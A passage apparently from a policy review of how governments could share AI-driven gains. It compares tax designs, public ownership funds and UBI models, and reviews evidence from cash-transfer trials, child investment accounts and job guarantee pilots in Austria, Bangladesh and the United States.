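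A ban on selling would keep each of the nine at 9.3, but it would also remove much of the difference between owning a share and receiving cash. A share that cannot be sold and carries no vote is close to a cash payment linked to capital income.

The model deliberately leaves out how people decide to save and invest, and whether they would move capital abroad to avoid a tax. This favours the policies at the top of the ranking, because the owner in the model keeps investing however much the state takes. Growiec and colleagues speculate that a tax would give owners more reason than a fund would to hide capital or lobby for a slower-growing UBI.

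*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) includes some of these reactions. It simulates 2,000 households that save, earn different returns on their wealth and respond to a wealth tax by under-reporting or moving assets abroad. Without a government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a UBI lowers it to 0.58, while a 2% yearly wealth tax, paid partly in shares, lowers it to 0.15. Capital flight is modest, with only about 7.6% of household wealth ending up offshore even under a 5% tax.

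Wossnig describes these effects as an upper limit, because in the model the state takes the shares at book value and their price never reacts. The comparison also measures only wealth. A household that spends its whole UBI on rent and food lives better but owns no more than before, so the result does not show that cash doesn't help the poor.

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue for ownership on the grounds that returns on capital outpace economic growth, so owners keep pulling ahead, and a UBI "does not alter the dynamic". The simulation supports them on wealth. But a stake changes the dynamic only if some of its return stays invested, because someone who spends the whole dividend each year builds up nothing beyond the original stake.

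In one version of Wossnig's simulation, the state's debt grows without limit even though a citizens' fund owns capital and pays everyone a dividend. The state in that version also promises a UBI, spends 10% of output on running costs and collects an income tax of only 15%. In a version with a UBI and a 30% income tax, the state remains solvent.

Countries that import their AI have a different problem, because foreign companies can come to own much of their capital, and a wealth tax on residents does not apply to those companies. Wossnig uses Britain as the example and assumes that a foreign company charges licence fees worth about 13% of British output every year. If the company invests the fees in British shares, it eventually owns about 70% of the country's capital. A 30% tax on the fees as they leave the country, with the revenue paid out to residents, reduces that share to about 40%.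 That rate is higher than most tax treaties allow, and 70% is the extreme case, in which the company spends none of the fees on British goods.

### Whether payments slow the loss of jobs

The models discussed so far treat the speed of automation as given. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines why companies might automate more than is good even for their owners. Laid-off workers spend less, but their former employer bears only a small part of the lost sales.

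In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half of their income in the industry, and a laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay. Replacing someone who earned $100 saves the company $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. In an industry of ten equal companies, the one that made the cut loses only $3.50 of those sales. Each company therefore automates more than would maximise the companies' joint profit, whatever its rivals do. In a very crowded market, they automate twice as much as would maximise it.

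A UBI doesn't change this calculation, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. A tax on capital income doesn't either, since it takes the same fraction of profit however the company earned it. Giving workers equity narrows the gap but doesn't close it. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, only a tax on each automated task removes the incentive.

By the same formula, a benefit that goes only to people who lose their jobs would shrink the problem, because it replaces part of the lost spending. The basic model exaggerates the effect by assuming that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but the authors report that relaxing this assumption does not eliminate the effect. Cash and ownership may therefore distribute the income from automation without slowing automation.

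### Taxing what people spend or what they own

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend a different order of taxes because people in their model choose how much to save. They start with an economy in which AI has replaced most work but people still consume most of what it produces.

Taxes on wages then raise little. If working hours respond moderately to pay (an elasticity of 0.5), the paper's formula implies that a government could collect at most 46% of output from labour when the capital share is 40%, 18% when it is 80%, and 5% when it is 95%.

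Korinek and Lockwood would replace most of this revenue with a tax on consumption. A 25% sales tax works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Someone with $100 in the bank can buy goods worth $80 before tax, and the tax rate is the same if they wait a year to spend the money. A tax on the returns to saving discourages saving, so people invest less and the economy has fewer machines. In their model, a government can always replace such a tax with a mix of other taxes that leaves nobody worse off.

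They allow two exceptions. If evasion or administrative trouble keeps the consumption tax too low, a tax on capital income can help as a second choice. Governments should also tax rents, meaning profits above what was needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits. Taxing rents does not discourage investment, and AI companies may earn large ones. But rents are hard to tell apart from the reward for a risk that paid off.

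The advice changes if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest what they earn, or if a few human owners already have everything they want to buy. Little of the output is then consumed, so the government has to tax capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where cutting too much now leaves less for later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With less flexible preferences and fast growth, it is about 11%.

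Growiec and colleagues prefer capital taxes at every stage, because a consumption tax also falls on wages and on the UBI itself. Whether capital taxes are the better choice depends mainly on how much they would reduce investment. Growiec and colleagues leave this effect out, and Korinek and Lockwood derive it from a theory of how households plan over an infinite future. Nobody has measured it in an economy without much paid work.

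### Public stakes as insurance

Both papers are favourable to public ownership. Korinek and Lockwood list sovereign wealth funds, voluntary windfall pledges and universal basic capital as steps to take before AI displaces most workers. They value ownership stakes as insurance, because the payouts would be largest when wage tax receipts collapsed.

Korinek and Lockwood also see public stakes as a way around a difficulty with taxing wealth. A surprise one-time tax on capital would do less harm than a yearly tax on returns, because the capital already exists. But investors would expect the government to do it again, and many people would call it expropriation. A government that buys shares with tax revenue avoids both objections, although it has to raise the revenue. The compulsory transfer in Sanders's bill resembles the surprise tax, which they consider impractical, so their support for public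 funds does not extend easily to his.

People with savings could try to insure themselves by buying AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models why this would not fully protect them. Ordinary households cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that haven't yet listed on a stock exchange, so they miss part of the gain from AI. A public fund could negotiate for such shares, as the American government might with OpenAI. For most people, the larger obstacle is having nothing to invest. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, and conclude that governments would have to put the first money into people's accounts.

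### Paying people to work

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the state returns the tax revenue as equal payments to everyone. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, replies that this may not be the best way to help people who lose their careers. The model includes no other means of redistribution, so it can't show that equal payments are better than the alternatives. Weinzierl would consider large negative taxes on earnings, so that the state adds to what a person earns. The subsidy could support meaningful but badly paid work, or new work in fields such as space development.

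In the ten-person economy, the public fund has 40 to hand out. It could give everyone 4 as a UBI or give each of the ten workers 4 as a wage subsidy, and either way each of the nine would have 9.3. If one of the nine lost her job, she would have 5.3 under the UBI but only 1.3 under the subsidy.

A subsidy set as a percentage of pay would also shrink as wages fall. A 50% subsidy adds 2 to a wage of 4 but only 0.05 to a wage of 0.1. The state would have to pay a fixed amount per hour instead, which amounts to a job guarantee once the market wage is close to zero.

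Weinzierl presents the idea as an intuition and accepts that nobody may know the full effects of a large, permanent UBI until a country tries one. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, in which tying payments to work makes sense only if the work brings benefits that people ignore when they decide whether to take a job. For example, a town may be calmer when its residents have somewhere to go each morning, or a person may underestimate how much a daily routine helps. Otherwise people are better off choosing for themselves. The disagreement is about facts, and the job guarantee pilots provide direct evidence on it.

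Weinzierl is also less worried about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends and company profits, although standard theory implies they shouldn't. Weinzierl thinks these taxes help citizens accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may outweigh the lost investment. The argument would be stronger if the owners of AI became enormously rich.

### What a payment of 11% of output would require

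Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how capable AI must be to pay for a transfer of 11% of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each adult in the United States. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that running AI uses up 60% of the income it generates. If the government captures 14.5% of that income, roughly the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks machines can do. If the government captures 33%, AI must be 3.2 times as productive.

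The first of these answers, a multiple of 5.6, is impossible under the study's assumptions because it implies capital income of 190% of GDP. After costs of 60%, a government that captures 14.5% receives 5.8% of capital income. Capital income cannot exceed GDP, so the government can never collect more than 5.8% of GDP, about half of what it needs. If it captures 33%, it can collect enough, but only if capital takes 83% of output.

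The multiples have another flaw. Nayebi's production function puts AI capability inside an expression with a negative exponent, so more capable AI lowers total output if the amounts of capital and labour stay the same. It is therefore safer to set the multiples aside and keep the budget equation:

payment as a share of GDP = public share of capital income × (1 − cost share) × capital share of GDP

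The table uses it to find the public share that would pay for 11% of GDP.

| Capital share of GDP | Public share needed, no costs | Public share needed, costs of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 69% |
| 60% | 18% | 46% |
| 80% | 14% | 34% |
| 100% | 11% | 28% |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns. Nayebi bases the 60% on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs. The deduction may also count some running costs twice, because much of an economy's capital income is what companies have left after paying those costs.

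The public share can come from taxes, shareholdings or licence fees. Nayebi points out that countries with large public investments, such as Singapore, receive a larger share than they would from taxes alone. Breaking up AI monopolies could make a payment harder to fund, because competition lowers prices, which benefits customers but reduces the profit from which the state takes its share.

Even in the column without costs, a public share of 14.5% would be enough only once capital took about 76% of GDP. American corporate tax receipts already fund other spending, so the government would need the shares in the table on top of what it collects now, while its receipts from wages were falling.

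## Trials that gave people monthly cash, lump sums or investment accounts

Nayebi calculates how a government could afford to pay every adult about $12,000 a year. OpenResearch, a non-profit lab, has already paid that amount to a thousand people in an American trial that Altman helped to fund. The trial's results provide a baseline for judging the alternatives to cash.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

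OpenResearch enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in northern Texas and northern Illinois. Their households earned about $29,900 a year on average. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, picked by lottery, received $1,000 a month. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined those surveys with employers' reports to state agencies. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. The employment figure is uncertain because the estimated fall was 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 points using the employers' reports, which miss much contract and gig work.

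Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Households earned about 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received. At that rate, a government would have to pay such a household about $1,390 a month to raise its monthly income by $1,000.

Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality, although cash could in theory help people hold out for a better job. They could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did barely changed, and the new businesses were small, such as T-shirt printing. Smaller payments seem to affect work less. Vivalt and colleagues cite two trials that had no detectable effect on employment, one paying $400 a month in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and the other paying $333 a month to new mothers in four cities.

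In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients reported spending at least $300 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on housing, food and cars. The true figure is probably higher because people forget purchases when they answer surveys. Recipients also built up slightly more savings, but they took on about as much extra debt, so after $36,000 in payments their net worth was almost the same as the comparison group's.

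Advocates of ownership can fairly cite that result, but these households spent the money on rent and food because they needed to. A share they couldn't sell would have increased their wealth without helping them pay for either.

Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large improvements in stress and food security that soon faded. Life satisfaction also improved only briefly. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

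People may have got used to the money. They also knew it would stop, and OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2025), a follow-up on parents and children, describes a surge in financial stress during the last months. The approaching end can't be the whole explanation, because most of the gains had disappeared by the second year. Inflation probably contributed. US consumer prices rose about 18% between the first and last payments, so the final $1,000 bought what roughly $850 had bought at the start.

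The same follow-up found that parents spent $32 more a month on their children, supervised them more closely and used slightly less physical punishment. These changes in parenting grew over the three years, unlike the relief from stress. Test scores and school attendance hardly changed, although pandemic closures disrupted schooling early in the trial.

After the payments ended, the employment gap between the two groups narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. So far, there is little evidence that three years of cash pushed people out of work permanently.

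### Twelve hundred euros a month in Germany

A much smaller German trial had a more positive result. From June 2021 to May 2024, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid 122 people €1,200 a month, and researchers compared them with 1,580 people who received nothing, according to DIW Berlin's *The real effects of basic income*. The recipients were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone and earned between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, according to CP24's *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income* (2025). The payment more than doubled the lowest earners' income.

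Recipients did not work less. They were more satisfied with their jobs and mentally healthier than the comparison group, according to the German business school Frankfurt School (2025).

The finding on work doesn't contradict the American one, because the German sample is too small to detect an effect of that size. WU Vienna's *Empirical Research* (2025) reports 107 recipients in the analysis. If nine in ten people in such a group have jobs, chance alone can move the employment rate by five or six points in either direction, which is more than the American effect. The trial does rule out a mass departure from work. The Germans also lived alone and earned a steady wage, whereas only 58% of the Americans had a job when their trial began and more than half had children at home.

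### Monthly income against a lump sum in Kenya

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave some villages a monthly income and others a single large payment, which makes its trial the closest experimental comparison of the two. The trial did not offer anyone capital. It covered 295 villages with 14,474 households, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. A lottery decided what each village received, and every adult in a village received the same.

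| Group | Villages | Payment per adult | Received after two years | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term income | 44 | $22.50 a month for 12 years | $540 | $2,700 |
| Short-term income | 80 | $22.50 a month for two years | $540 | Nothing |
| Lump sum | 71 | $500 at once | $500 | Nothing |
| Comparison | 100 | None | Nothing | Nothing |

After two years the three paid groups had received almost the same amount, so any difference between them came from when the money arrived and whether more was promised. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that the long-term income led to more businesses and higher profits, mostly outside farming. People worked as much as before but moved from working for others to working for themselves. The lump sum did at least as well, and the short-term income did noticeably worse than either.

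Banerjee and colleagues explain this by the cost of starting a business. A shop needs stock and a roof before it earns anything. If those cost $300, a lump sum pays for them on the first day, but someone who saves half of a $22.50 monthly payment needs 27 months, by which time the short-term payments have stopped. Poor villagers often can't borrow the rest, and savings kept at home are hard to protect from relatives and emergencies.

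People on the long-term income face the same slow start when they open a shop, but they know they can still buy food in year five if it fails. That makes it safer to put their other savings into the shop. Neighbours can also pool their payments and take turns receiving the whole pot. Banerjee also describes the weakness of a lump sum, "if it's gone, it's gone," in an interview in Community Jameel's *How universal basic income would work best*.

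The result complicates the case for a ban on selling shares, which rests on the fear that people would spend the proceeds. A lump sum is like the proceeds of a sale, and over these two years the Kenyan recipients turned theirs into businesses. But $500 can start a business in a village with few shops and little credit. It would not be enough in Dallas, and would be even less adequate where automated companies already supply most goods. The money also came from abroad and went to whole villages, so each new shop had customers with cash to spend. A payment that a country funds from its own taxes adds less spending, because taxpayers have less to spend.

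### Temporary money where there is work

In the two Kenyan income groups, people with the same amount of money behaved differently because some of them expected it to continue. The American and German trials resemble the short-term group, so their results may not show how people would respond to permanent payments. A permanent American payment might lead more people to give up work, since they would not need to worry about finding a job in three years. It might also lead more of them to train or start a business. Alaska's dividend is permanent, but it is too small to show what a larger payment would do.

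The payments were also small compared with a wage. The American recipients kept most of their earnings and received an extra $12,000 a year. A household that lost its entire income of $29,900 and received $12,000 would have to live on 40% of what it had before, and no one in these trials had to do that because of automation.

The most important limit of these trials is that jobs were available. Recipients who stopped working chose to, and could look for work again when the payments ended. If AI left few paid jobs, the 28 cents of lost earnings per dollar would shrink, because people would have less pay to give up, and the main economic objection to cash would weaken. The wellbeing results apply less well to that situation, because none of these trials measured how people feel when they have money and cannot find work. The trial that compared a job directly with cash comes closer to measuring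 this.

### A thousand dollars at birth in Oklahoma

The longest American test of giving people capital, SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK), began in 2007. It picked more than 2,700 newborns at random and put $1,000 in an investment account for 1,358 of them. The state opened each account automatically and owned it on the child's behalf, and the money was for college or other training. The control group received no such account.

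The deposit had grown to about $2,300 by the end of 2021, according to *Financial Facts* (Clancy, Beverly and colleagues, 2022), which works out at about 6% a year. WashU, the university that runs the experiment, reports that balances fell during the Great Recession and later recovered.

Parents in the treatment group also saved more of their own money for college. Brown School's *New Research* links the accounts to a more positive outlook, and Mott Foundation's *Seeding the future* reports that the children were more hopeful and had stronger maths skills. An account worth $2,300 pays for only a small part of a degree, so the money can't explain better maths. The researchers think that children and parents who know about the account come to expect college and prepare for it. That is plausible, but the researchers promote such accounts, the Mott Foundation funded the study, and some outcomes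 will improve by chance when a study measures many.

The children turned 18 in 2025. In the first year they could use the money, 150 of them sent a total of $349,550 to 70 colleges and trade schools, according to The College Investor. That is about one in nine of the children who had received accounts, and about $2,330 each. Others may still use theirs. These figures cover only the treatment group, so they can't show whether the accounts led more people to go to college.

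### Trump Accounts

A 2025 federal law applied a similar idea nationwide by creating Trump Accounts for American children under 18. The Treasury contributes $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028. Families, employers and charities can add money for any child with an account, up to a yearly limit of $5,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026).

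Until the year in which the child turns 18, the money in a Trump Account may go only into low-fee funds that track a broad index of mainly American shares, such as the S&P 500. The account is a type of traditional individual retirement account, so an adult holder can withdraw money for any purpose, but usually pays income tax and a 10% penalty on early withdrawals that don't qualify for an exception. These rules are looser than ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026) reports. It says holders can spend the money only on approved purposes such as tuition or a house.

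On 1 October 2026 the Treasury automatically opened accounts for 60 million children, on top of the 10 million whose parents had signed up. By December about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000 contribution, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). A parent must claim the account and then separately request it.

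SEED OK is most relevant to the new accounts here, because Oklahoma made both the account and the deposit automatic, and every child in the treatment group got the money. EconoTimes also cites a grant programme in Maine that reached only about 40% of children when parents had to opt in. Congress or the Treasury could close much of the gap by no longer requiring parents to make a request.

Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion in late November, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). More than 40 million of the accounts were empty. Only about $1 billion came from friends and family. The largest pledge, $6.25 billion, came from the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife, Susan.

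At 6% a year, the Oklahoma rate, the $1,000 federal deposit grows to about $2,850 after 18 years, although President Trump predicted that the children would be "quite rich" by adulthood. A family that also adds the full $5,000 every year ends up with about $157,000. The deposit gives poorer children a small stake, but the tax advantage is worth most to families with money to invest, so the accounts could widen the ownership gap they are meant to narrow.

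Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured using stakes in AI companies to seed the accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Congress would probably have to change the law before the accounts could hold AI shares, because the law excludes shares in individual companies and funds that track a single industry.

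If OpenAI gave 5% of its shares and the Treasury divided them equally among 70 million children's accounts, each child would get about $609. That is larger and more visible than the $6 a year a fund could pay every American from the same stake. But a baby born in 2025 could not use the money until 2043, and a 45-year-old who loses her job to AI before then would get nothing.

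## Job guarantee pilots with a comparison group

A job guarantee would offer someone who loses her job to AI paid work within months. It would cost more to run than cash payments, so the work needs to benefit her in ways that money does not. Researchers have looked for such benefits in an Austrian town, a refugee camp in Bangladesh and four American areas.

### The Marienthal guarantee

Marienthal, a settlement in the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl, lost its one large factory in the Great Depression, and most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda and two colleagues described the damage in a 1933 study. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, regular activity, contact with others, a shared purpose and a recognised place in society.

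From October 2020 to March 2024 the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the scheme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

Participants first spent about eight weeks in training and counselling. They could lose their unemployment benefit if they skipped this stage, but accepting the job was voluntary. The service then helped them look for an ordinary employer, and paid that employer's labour costs in full for three months and 66% of them for the next nine. Anyone who found no employer could join a new social enterprise, which did work for the municipality and the region. Its staff renovated furniture, kept public gardens, helped elderly residents and planned a bicycle trail. One man of 60, who had sent more than 600 applications in three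 years, catalogued the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

Pay was the minimum that collective agreements set for each occupation, about €1,500 a month, while the average wage in the municipality was €3,308. Over the whole period 112 people qualified, and 80 of them found work: 45 at the social enterprise, 22 with subsidised employers and 13 in unsubsidised jobs. Nobody who received an offer after the training refused it.

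### Early and late starters

Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs matched on sex, age, education, migration background, health, benefit level and time out of work. A lottery then determined which member of each pair started first. Without the pairing, a lottery among so few people could easily have put most of the older or sicker ones in the same group. The early group started work in December 2020 and the late group in April 2021, so a survey in February 2021 compared people in work with people who had just begun their training.

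Apart from income, the scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is always better. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the programme had no effect.

| Outcome | Early starters | Late starters | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | under 0.1% |
| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.4% |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3% |
| Recognition from others | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
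| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Contact with others | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Structure of the day | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 | 31% |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61% |

Kasy and Lehner conclude that the job brought large gains in all five of Jahoda's benefits. The table supports this for recognition and, less firmly, for activity. The differences between the groups on the other three are small enough to be due to chance, since only about 20 people in each group answered these questions.

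They also combine the five benefits with a sixth measure, relief from financial strain, into a single index, which rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Financial relief accounts for almost a third of that rise. Some of the rest may come from money too, because the early starters had €392 a month more to live on. Kasy and Lehner doubt that this sum explains the effects, but they had no group that received the same money without a job.

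Early and late starters rated their own status about equally, but both groups rated it higher than jobless people in three similar towns did (about 0.60 against 0.50). Kasy and Lehner suggest that people felt better as soon as they knew a job was coming. However, only 34% of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, against 73% in Gramatneusiedl, so the two groups of respondents may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

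A second survey in February 2022 again compared participants with people in these towns. The gaps in status, economic security and the combined index remained. The income gap shrank from about €390 a month for the early starters in 2021 to about €136 for all participants, partly because incomes in the other towns had risen. This weakens the claim that the first year's effects largely lasted, at least for income.

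### Effects on the town and the budget

To measure the effect on the whole town, Kasy and Lehner built a synthetic control from seven other municipalities, with nearly half the weight on one town, Ebreichsdorf. They published the weights before the programme began, so they could not choose a flattering comparison later.

Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population. None of 25 similar towns had as large a fall in the same calculation. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but around 30% of the other towns had a fall at least as large, so the drop could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that guaranteed jobs pushed other people out of work. If every guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen by almost half. They would have noticed a rise that large, but they could have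 missed a smaller one.

People also kept looking for work while they waited to qualify. Residents in their first nine months of unemployment found jobs faster than people in the comparison towns.

Over three and a half years, participants spent 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs made up 518 of the 555 extra days. Ordinary employment added 29 days and self-employment 9, so the scheme increased employment mainly by supplying jobs and only slightly by leading people to jobs in the market.

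Public spending was €1,092 a month per participant and €850 per jobless person in the comparison towns, so the guarantee cost an extra €242 a month, or about €2,900 a year, per participant. The extra cost was low because Austria was already paying each jobless person in the comparison towns about €723 a month in benefits. In a country that pays the long-term unemployed little or nothing, most of the €1,092 would be new spending.

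Kasy and Lehner calculate that, until the end of 2022, the guarantee cost an extra €388 a month for each participant and raised their income by €390. On those figures, it gave participants as much money as a cash payment of the same cost, as well as the other benefits. The guarantee compares less well with cash if the €136 in the 2022 survey is more accurate. But about 30% of the programme's cost returned to the state as payroll taxes and social insurance contributions.

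The scheme ended on schedule in March 2024. The evaluation also stops then, so it cannot show whether people kept working or lost what they had gained. The European Commission has since provided €23 million for further pilots elsewhere.

The cost of such jobs has been in dispute in France for years. Under a 2016 law, ten areas set up companies that hire local people who have been out of work for a year or more, on permanent contracts at the minimum wage. A second law in 2020 allowed 50 more areas to join. Campaigners for these "zero long-term unemployment" areas argue that the state can fund the jobs largely from what unemployment already costs it. Government inspectors concluded in 2019 that the savings were much smaller than the campaigners had estimated. The savings depend heavily on who takes the jobs, because the state saves nothing on benefits when a company hires someone who received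 none.

### Paid work against the same sum in cash

The Austrian trial could not separate the effect of the job from the effect of the money that came with it. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the two among Rohingya refugees living in camps in Bangladesh after fleeing ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The law barred them from formal jobs. Only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month, and 78% qualified as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

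The researchers divided 745 people by lottery into three groups for eight weeks. One group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. A second received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a person could normally consume. The third earned the same 450 taka by working about three days a week. They walked around their part of the camp four times each working day and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as cooking, napping or sitting idle. This took about two and a half hours a day.

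Work improved a combined score of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 units. The cash improved it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than people in the group that received almost nothing. Workers also reported fewer days of illness, did better on memory and arithmetic tests, and took more risks in a game played for real money. Cash raised life satisfaction about as much as the job did. Six weeks after the trial ended, the former workers still reported more wellbeing and less stress than the group that had received almost nothing.

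The researchers then offered the workers one more week. Each person named the lowest wage they would accept, and a random draw set the wage on offer, so anyone who asked for too much risked losing the work. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers gave these people a choice between working unpaid and receiving up to 200 taka for answering a brief survey. Most chose the work. By the paper's count, 55% of all the workers in effect gave up 200 taka, more than a day's pay, to keep working. (The abstract by Hussam and colleagues gives 66% as the share who would forgo cash to work for free.) Almost everyone who had asked for the extra week then did the work.

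People might have worked unpaid because they hoped the charity that ran the scheme would later hire them. To test this, the researchers gave a random half of the participants a certificate to show employers. The certificate made no difference to the workers' wellbeing, and six weeks later they were no more likely than the cash group to have work or to expect it.

The benefit most likely came from workers feeling more valuable to their families, an effect found almost entirely among men. Men's ratings of their value to their families rose when they worked and fell when they received cash, whereas women's rose in both cases. The researchers found little evidence that having company, a fixed schedule or relief from boredom mattered much. Each additional day since someone last worked was associated with lower wellbeing, so being employed was not enough on its own.

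This is the best evidence that work can give people something that money does not, but the setting makes it hard to generalise. The job was light and part-time, had no harsh bosses, and lasted only eight weeks. The workers had almost nothing else useful to do, and many came from families in which men were expected to earn the living.

By Korinek and Lockwood's test, Weinzierl's case for subsidising work holds only if people overlook some of the benefits of a job. After eight weeks, most of the refugees would give up money to keep working, so they did not overlook the benefits to themselves. This favours offering jobs to people who want them over requiring people to take a job to get an income. People who have never had a job, or have been without one for years, may judge its value less well.

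### Guaranteed jobs for American teenagers

Neither trial shows whether a government can find enough useful work for a large number of people. An American programme, the Youth Incentive Entitlement Pilot Projects, came closer to showing this. From spring 1978 to August 1980, it promised a minimum-wage job to every 16- to 19-year-old in 17 areas who came from a poor household and had not finished high school. The jobs were part-time during term and full-time in summer, and participants had to stay in school or return to it. About 76,000 teenagers took a job.

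Evaluators compared four of these areas with similar places that had no guarantee: Baltimore with Cleveland, Cincinnati with Louisville, Denver with Phoenix, and one group of rural Mississippi counties with another. More than half of the eligible teenagers took a guaranteed job. Over the programme's life, about 41% of those eligible had a job at any given time, compared with an estimated 25% without the programme. During the school year, the employment rate of young black men doubled from 21% to 43%, close to the rate for young white men in the same areas.

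Farkas, Smith and Stromsdorfer (1983), in *The Youth Entitlement Demonstration*, take this as strong evidence that most of these teenagers wanted jobs but were out of work because employers did not want to hire them at the minimum wage. They estimate that 31.6% of the guaranteed jobs displaced other employment, so about two-thirds were a net gain. The Gramatneusiedl pilot showed no clear displacement, but it had only a few dozen people in guaranteed jobs in a labour force of about 4,000.

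About 57% of eligible teenagers who were already in school joined the programme in its first 18 months, compared with 29% of those who had dropped out. *Lessons From a Job Guarantee* (Gueron, 1984) reports no significant effect on enrolment, graduation or dropping out, although employment and earnings stayed higher after the jobs ended. In autumn 1981, eligible teenagers from the youngest group earned about $10 a week more than their counterparts elsewhere, or roughly three hours' pay at the minimum wage.

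Auditors from the General Accounting Office inspected the jobs and reported to Congress in *CETA Demonstration Provides Lessons On Implementing Youth Programs* (1980). They found that 81% of workplaces encouraged good work habits, 74% supervised the teenagers adequately and 73% gave them enough useful work. But 40% of the 5,200 workplaces failed on at least one of the three. Some had too many teenagers for the work available, and some paid them for days when they were absent. Most counsellors spent more time collecting time cards and delivering pay than giving advice.

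The programme cost about $4,600 a year per participant, 37% of which went to management. The Labor Department chose the local authorities by competition, and an outside contractor stepped in whenever they struggled, so GAO questioned whether the pilot was a fair test of the idea. Even so, Denver had to stop accepting new participants in June 1979. A national guarantee would have to include weaker local authorities and give them less help.

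Gueron is more optimistic, and points out that existing local agencies delivered jobs on a large scale. She estimates that a nationwide version for the same kind of teenagers would cost $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year in 1980 dollars. India has guaranteed rural work to far more people than any of these pilots reached.

### Work that a machine could do

All three programmes served people whom employers had passed over or the law had barred from working, while most other adults in Austria and the United States had ordinary jobs. But after widespread automation, many applicants would be people who had recently earned good wages. An accountant on the average wage in Gramatneusiedl would lose more than half her pay by taking a guaranteed job there. Nearly half of the Austrian placements were with ordinary employers, and a temporary wage subsidy would do little to persuade such employers to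 hire a person if a machine were cheaper.

The pilots would then have to rely on public jobs, and the American audit suggests that useful ones become harder to find as programmes grow. AI could make this worse by doing the clerical work that such programmes often provide. Elderly care, gardening and repairs would stay human work for longer, mainly because machines are still bad at some of it or because people prefer a human.

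Nobody in these trials was told that a machine could do the job just as well. The refugees learned that their records would help charities plan services, and believing this may have been part of why they found the work satisfying. Some evidence suggests that work can keep its value even when a machine could do it. Of the 39 jobs that the Austrian social enterprise had created by late 2022, 20 were for carpenters and tailors, although factories have long made furniture and clothes more cheaply. Hussam and colleagues also cite a study in which 94% of people in jobs that sociologists regard as useless or alienating called their own work meaningful. But customers or employers were still paying for those jobs, which suggests that somebody needs them done.

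Status may also depend on how many other people have jobs. Paid work was rare in the camp, so it could set a person apart in a way that a job guaranteed to everyone would not. The trial gives some evidence against this explanation, because workers' standing in the community hardly changed once the researchers allowed for their standing in the family. If family respect matters most, the value of a guaranteed job would depend largely on whether relatives still admire a wage the household could live without.

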